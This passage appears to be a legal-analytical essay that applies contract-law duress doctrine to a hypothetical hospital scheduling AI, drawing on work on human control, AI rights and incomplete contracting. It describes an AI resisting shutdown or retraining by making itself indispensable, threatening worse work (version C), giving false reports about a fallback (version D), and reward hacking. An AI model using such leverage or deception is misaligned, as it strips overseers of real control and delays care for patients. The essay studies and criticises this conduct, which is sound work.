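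Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from a person's decision to switch an AI off. They argue that people are in control only if the AI follows their instructions and does not inappropriately influence the decision to disengage. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might steer a conversation so that the user never asks it to stop. They set three conditions:

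- obedience, which means that the AI always shuts down when someone tells it to;
- vigilance, which means that the person asks for a shutdown whenever they can expect it to turn out better than letting the AI continue;
- caution, which means that the expected result of a shutdown is no worse than a neutral level, set at zero.

Carey and Everitt added the third condition, caution, because an AI could meet the other two and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. In the hospital example, leaving the faulty AI in service is worth −20 to the hospitals because check-ups are late. Well-informed managers will stop it if they have a working fallback, since stopping it is then worth 0. Without a fallback, stopping it is worth −100, so they will leave it running. The AI can obey every order and the managers can make the best choice open to them, but the kidney patients still get late check-ups.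 The AI fails only the caution condition, because −100 is below zero.

The AI in version D therefore fails the caution condition without making any demand. The AI in versions A and B also fails it, despite having done nothing wrong, because the condition, unlike duress, doesn't depend on how the managers came to be trapped, only on whether they are. The condition describes what overseers need, but it is no basis for blaming an AI or its supplier.

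The condition is also very strict, since stopping many useful systems does harm. Carey and Everitt mention an AI that runs an electricity network, which could be dangerous to switch off suddenly. They write that an AI should ideally return control to people responsibly when it shuts down. The hospital's AI might then pass if it kept a safe handover possible. They also acknowledge a harder problem, that vigilance and caution both depend on what people truly value. Developers who could specify those values exactly could build them into the AI and would have much less need for instructions.

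They also examine a weaker standard, non-obstruction, which requires an AI to leave people at least as well off as a shutdown would, even if they change their minds about what they want. An indispensable AI can pass because keeping it (−20) is better for people than shutting it down (−100). The practical benefit test in *Williams v Roffey* has the same weakness, since a concession looks more valuable when the alternative is worse.

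### An AI is not a party to a contract

An AI cannot legally be the other party to the hospital group's contract, so the contract would be with the supplier. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems are the property of the companies that create them, and that a bargain between a person and an AI is at best unenforceable.

If the supplier had designed the AI to make the threat in version C, the hospital group could claim duress against the supplier. If the AI made the threat unprompted and the group renewed its contract as a result, the Restatement's rule on threats by outsiders might let the group cancel the renewal, unless the supplier had innocently relied on the deal. A court would first have to decide whether an AI's message can count as an outsider's threat.

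The missing contract matters less if the managers use the tests only to judge their own decision. They have promised the AI nothing that a court would enforce, so they can legally change their minds at any time. But a postponement can become policy. A year later, a new manager may assume that the group chose the delay freely and see no reason to reconsider it. The tests give that manager a reason to check whether the group had a real choice.

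Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the legal power to make contracts, own property and sue for civil wrongs. Their proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems at least as capable as people that can pursue their own goals. If an AI's goals overlap with a company's by 40 per cent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the company has a strong incentive to switch off or reprogram the AI, which gives the AI an incentive to resist. In their model, each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off if neither did.

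They argue that a right not to be shut down would not solve this on its own. People could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and whatever the AI gained from the right, its owner would lose. Contracts are different because both sides can gain from trade. An AI might trade a medical discovery for computing power, and over many such exchanges peace would become worth more than a fight.

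The point about credibility is a reason to take version D seriously. If an AI cannot rely on a promise to leave it alone, the managers' lack of a fallback protects it better, because they could break the promise in a minute but need nine months to replace the AI.

Contract rights might reduce this problem by giving the AI something to lose, and Salib and Goldstein think penalties could then deter fraud. But an AI with these rights might also be free to drive a hard bargain. It could decline to renew an agreement, which would leave an English hospital group in much the same position as Times Travel. A company could also put an AI under duress by threatening to delete it if it refused the company's terms. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on the AI having goals it can pursue through trade, so it may not apply to a scheduling system that has no use for property.

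### Cancelling a concession while the dependence lasts

Suppose the AI threatens to work less well, and the managers agree to a year's delay but cancel it the next day. They still cannot stop the AI without losing the operations. Loral recovered its money after five years, but no one can undo a year of late check-ups for kidney patients.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses a distinction from economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to put a decision into practice. Cancelling the postponement confirms that the managers have formal authority, which they never lost. They will not regain real authority until they have a replacement for the AI.

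Cancellation does help once the replacement is ready. If the managers start work on it immediately, they can stop the AI after nine months instead of honouring the last three months of the delay. An AI that expects this has less to gain from a threat, but it could still gain nine months, or more if it delayed the replacement.

Overseers might instead offer the AI something in return for accepting the change. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a contract with a reward function, the scoring rule that developers use to train some AI systems. Neither can cover every situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. The hospitals' AI might have a similar fault if its developers rewarded it for keeping operating theatres busy but forgot to reward it for check-ups.

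When developers later want to correct the rule, they face something like a renegotiation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that a highly strategic AI may have to be "bought out", or given an incentive to accept new goals. They warn that the original rewards affect the terms of this buyout and may encourage the AI to act early to get a larger incentive. Neglecting the fallback would have that effect. On the earlier figures, managers who can stop the AI at no loss have little reason to offer anything for its cooperation, but managers facing a loss of 100 might offer a great deal.

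Paying an AI that has created this need would reward it for doing so, just as enforcing a higher price rewards a builder who makes himself irreplaceable. Developers could reduce the incentive by fixing the terms of any buyout before anyone depends on the AI. The strict option worked similarly in the experiments by Yao and colleagues, because the buyer could not reopen the price after the seller had invested.

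A buyout may also be unnecessary. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention designs in which an AI is uncertain about the right goal and so treats a correction as useful information. They describe their ideas about highly strategic AI as speculative, because nobody knew whether or how such systems would develop.

### Whose interests the AI may pursue

English courts tolerate hard bargaining because companies may pursue their own interests. In the *Times Travel* judgment, Lord Hodge quoted the legal scholar Jack Beatson, who wrote that a person permitted to do something may generally do it "for any reason or for none". PIA could cut the agent's tickets simply because this made the agent more likely to sign.

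An AI that works for its overseers has no such permission. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, an AI and its designer in principle share the designer's goal. Conflict arises because the goal the developers built in may differ from the one they meant. The managers never agreed that the AI could use that difference against them, so it should not have the defence of commercial self-interest. The reduction to 80 per cent in version C, which Lord Hodge would probably allow between companies, is then as objectionable as a threatened breach.

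Ting is a closer comparison to the AI than PIA is, because he had a duty to help the liquidators. Lord Hodge noted that the judgment against Ting emphasised his breach of this duty as well as his dishonesty. English law also treats relationships of trust more strictly than ordinary trade. When managers trust an AI's reports about the fallback, the doctrine of undue influence, which can apply without a threat, fits better than duress, although there would still have to be an agreement for a court to cancel.

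One objection is that an AI might have good reasons to oppose its overseers. Suppose retraining would correct the check-ups but make the AI worse at spotting urgent cases. The AI should tell the managers this, and it can do so as in version B, by giving them the facts and leaving the choice to them. In version C, the AI instead makes the quality of its work depend on what they choose.

AI developers' rules for their models are also stricter than the law for companies. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that it wants its models to use good judgment when instructions run out and to remain faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the models should also be truthful about what they do and strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for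 themselves. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

The threat in version C and the false reports in version D would both break these rules, whether or not the AI made a demand. The value OpenAI places on people's ability to choose might even apply to version A. A model that acted on this value could warn the managers, before they closed the old program, that doing so would leave them unable to stop the AI.

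These rules describe what a developer wants, but a model may not follow them. They may also be unclear in difficult cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. One hard case is whether an AI should mention the 600 operations before anyone asks, because the figure informs the managers but also discourages them from stopping the AI.

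### Whether the overseers accepted the risk

PIA's barrister argued that Times Travel had taken the risk of relying on one airline. A supplier could argue the same about the hospital managers, who closed their old program to save money in versions A, B and C. The argument is good in version A, where the managers' only complaint is about their own decision, but poor as an answer to the threat in version C, because they accepted that the AI would be hard to replace, not that it would use this against them. Chief Judge Fuld similarly did not hold Loral's reliance on one supplier against it.

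In version D, the managers kept a fallback and received false reports about it, so they did not knowingly accept the risk. Their failure to test the old program themselves need not count against them. In *The Cenk K*, the arbitrators did not blame the charterers, who had reasonably relied on the owners' promises, for failing to look for another ship. Testing the program would still have been sensible, because an AI's report on the system that might replace it deserves particular suspicion. The managers' case would be weaker if they had already caught the AI in a false report.

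The managers also do not bear most of the loss. Loral risked its own contracts, while the kidney patients had no say in closing the old program or delaying the retraining. Elhauge accepts that some agreements should be unlawful even when they follow a genuine warning, because they harm other people, as when blackmail keeps information from those who need it. A delay in retraining could be unacceptable for a similar reason. In version B, the AI has treated the managers fairly and they have chosen the lesser harm, but a patient whose kidney disease gets worse during that year could still reasonably object.
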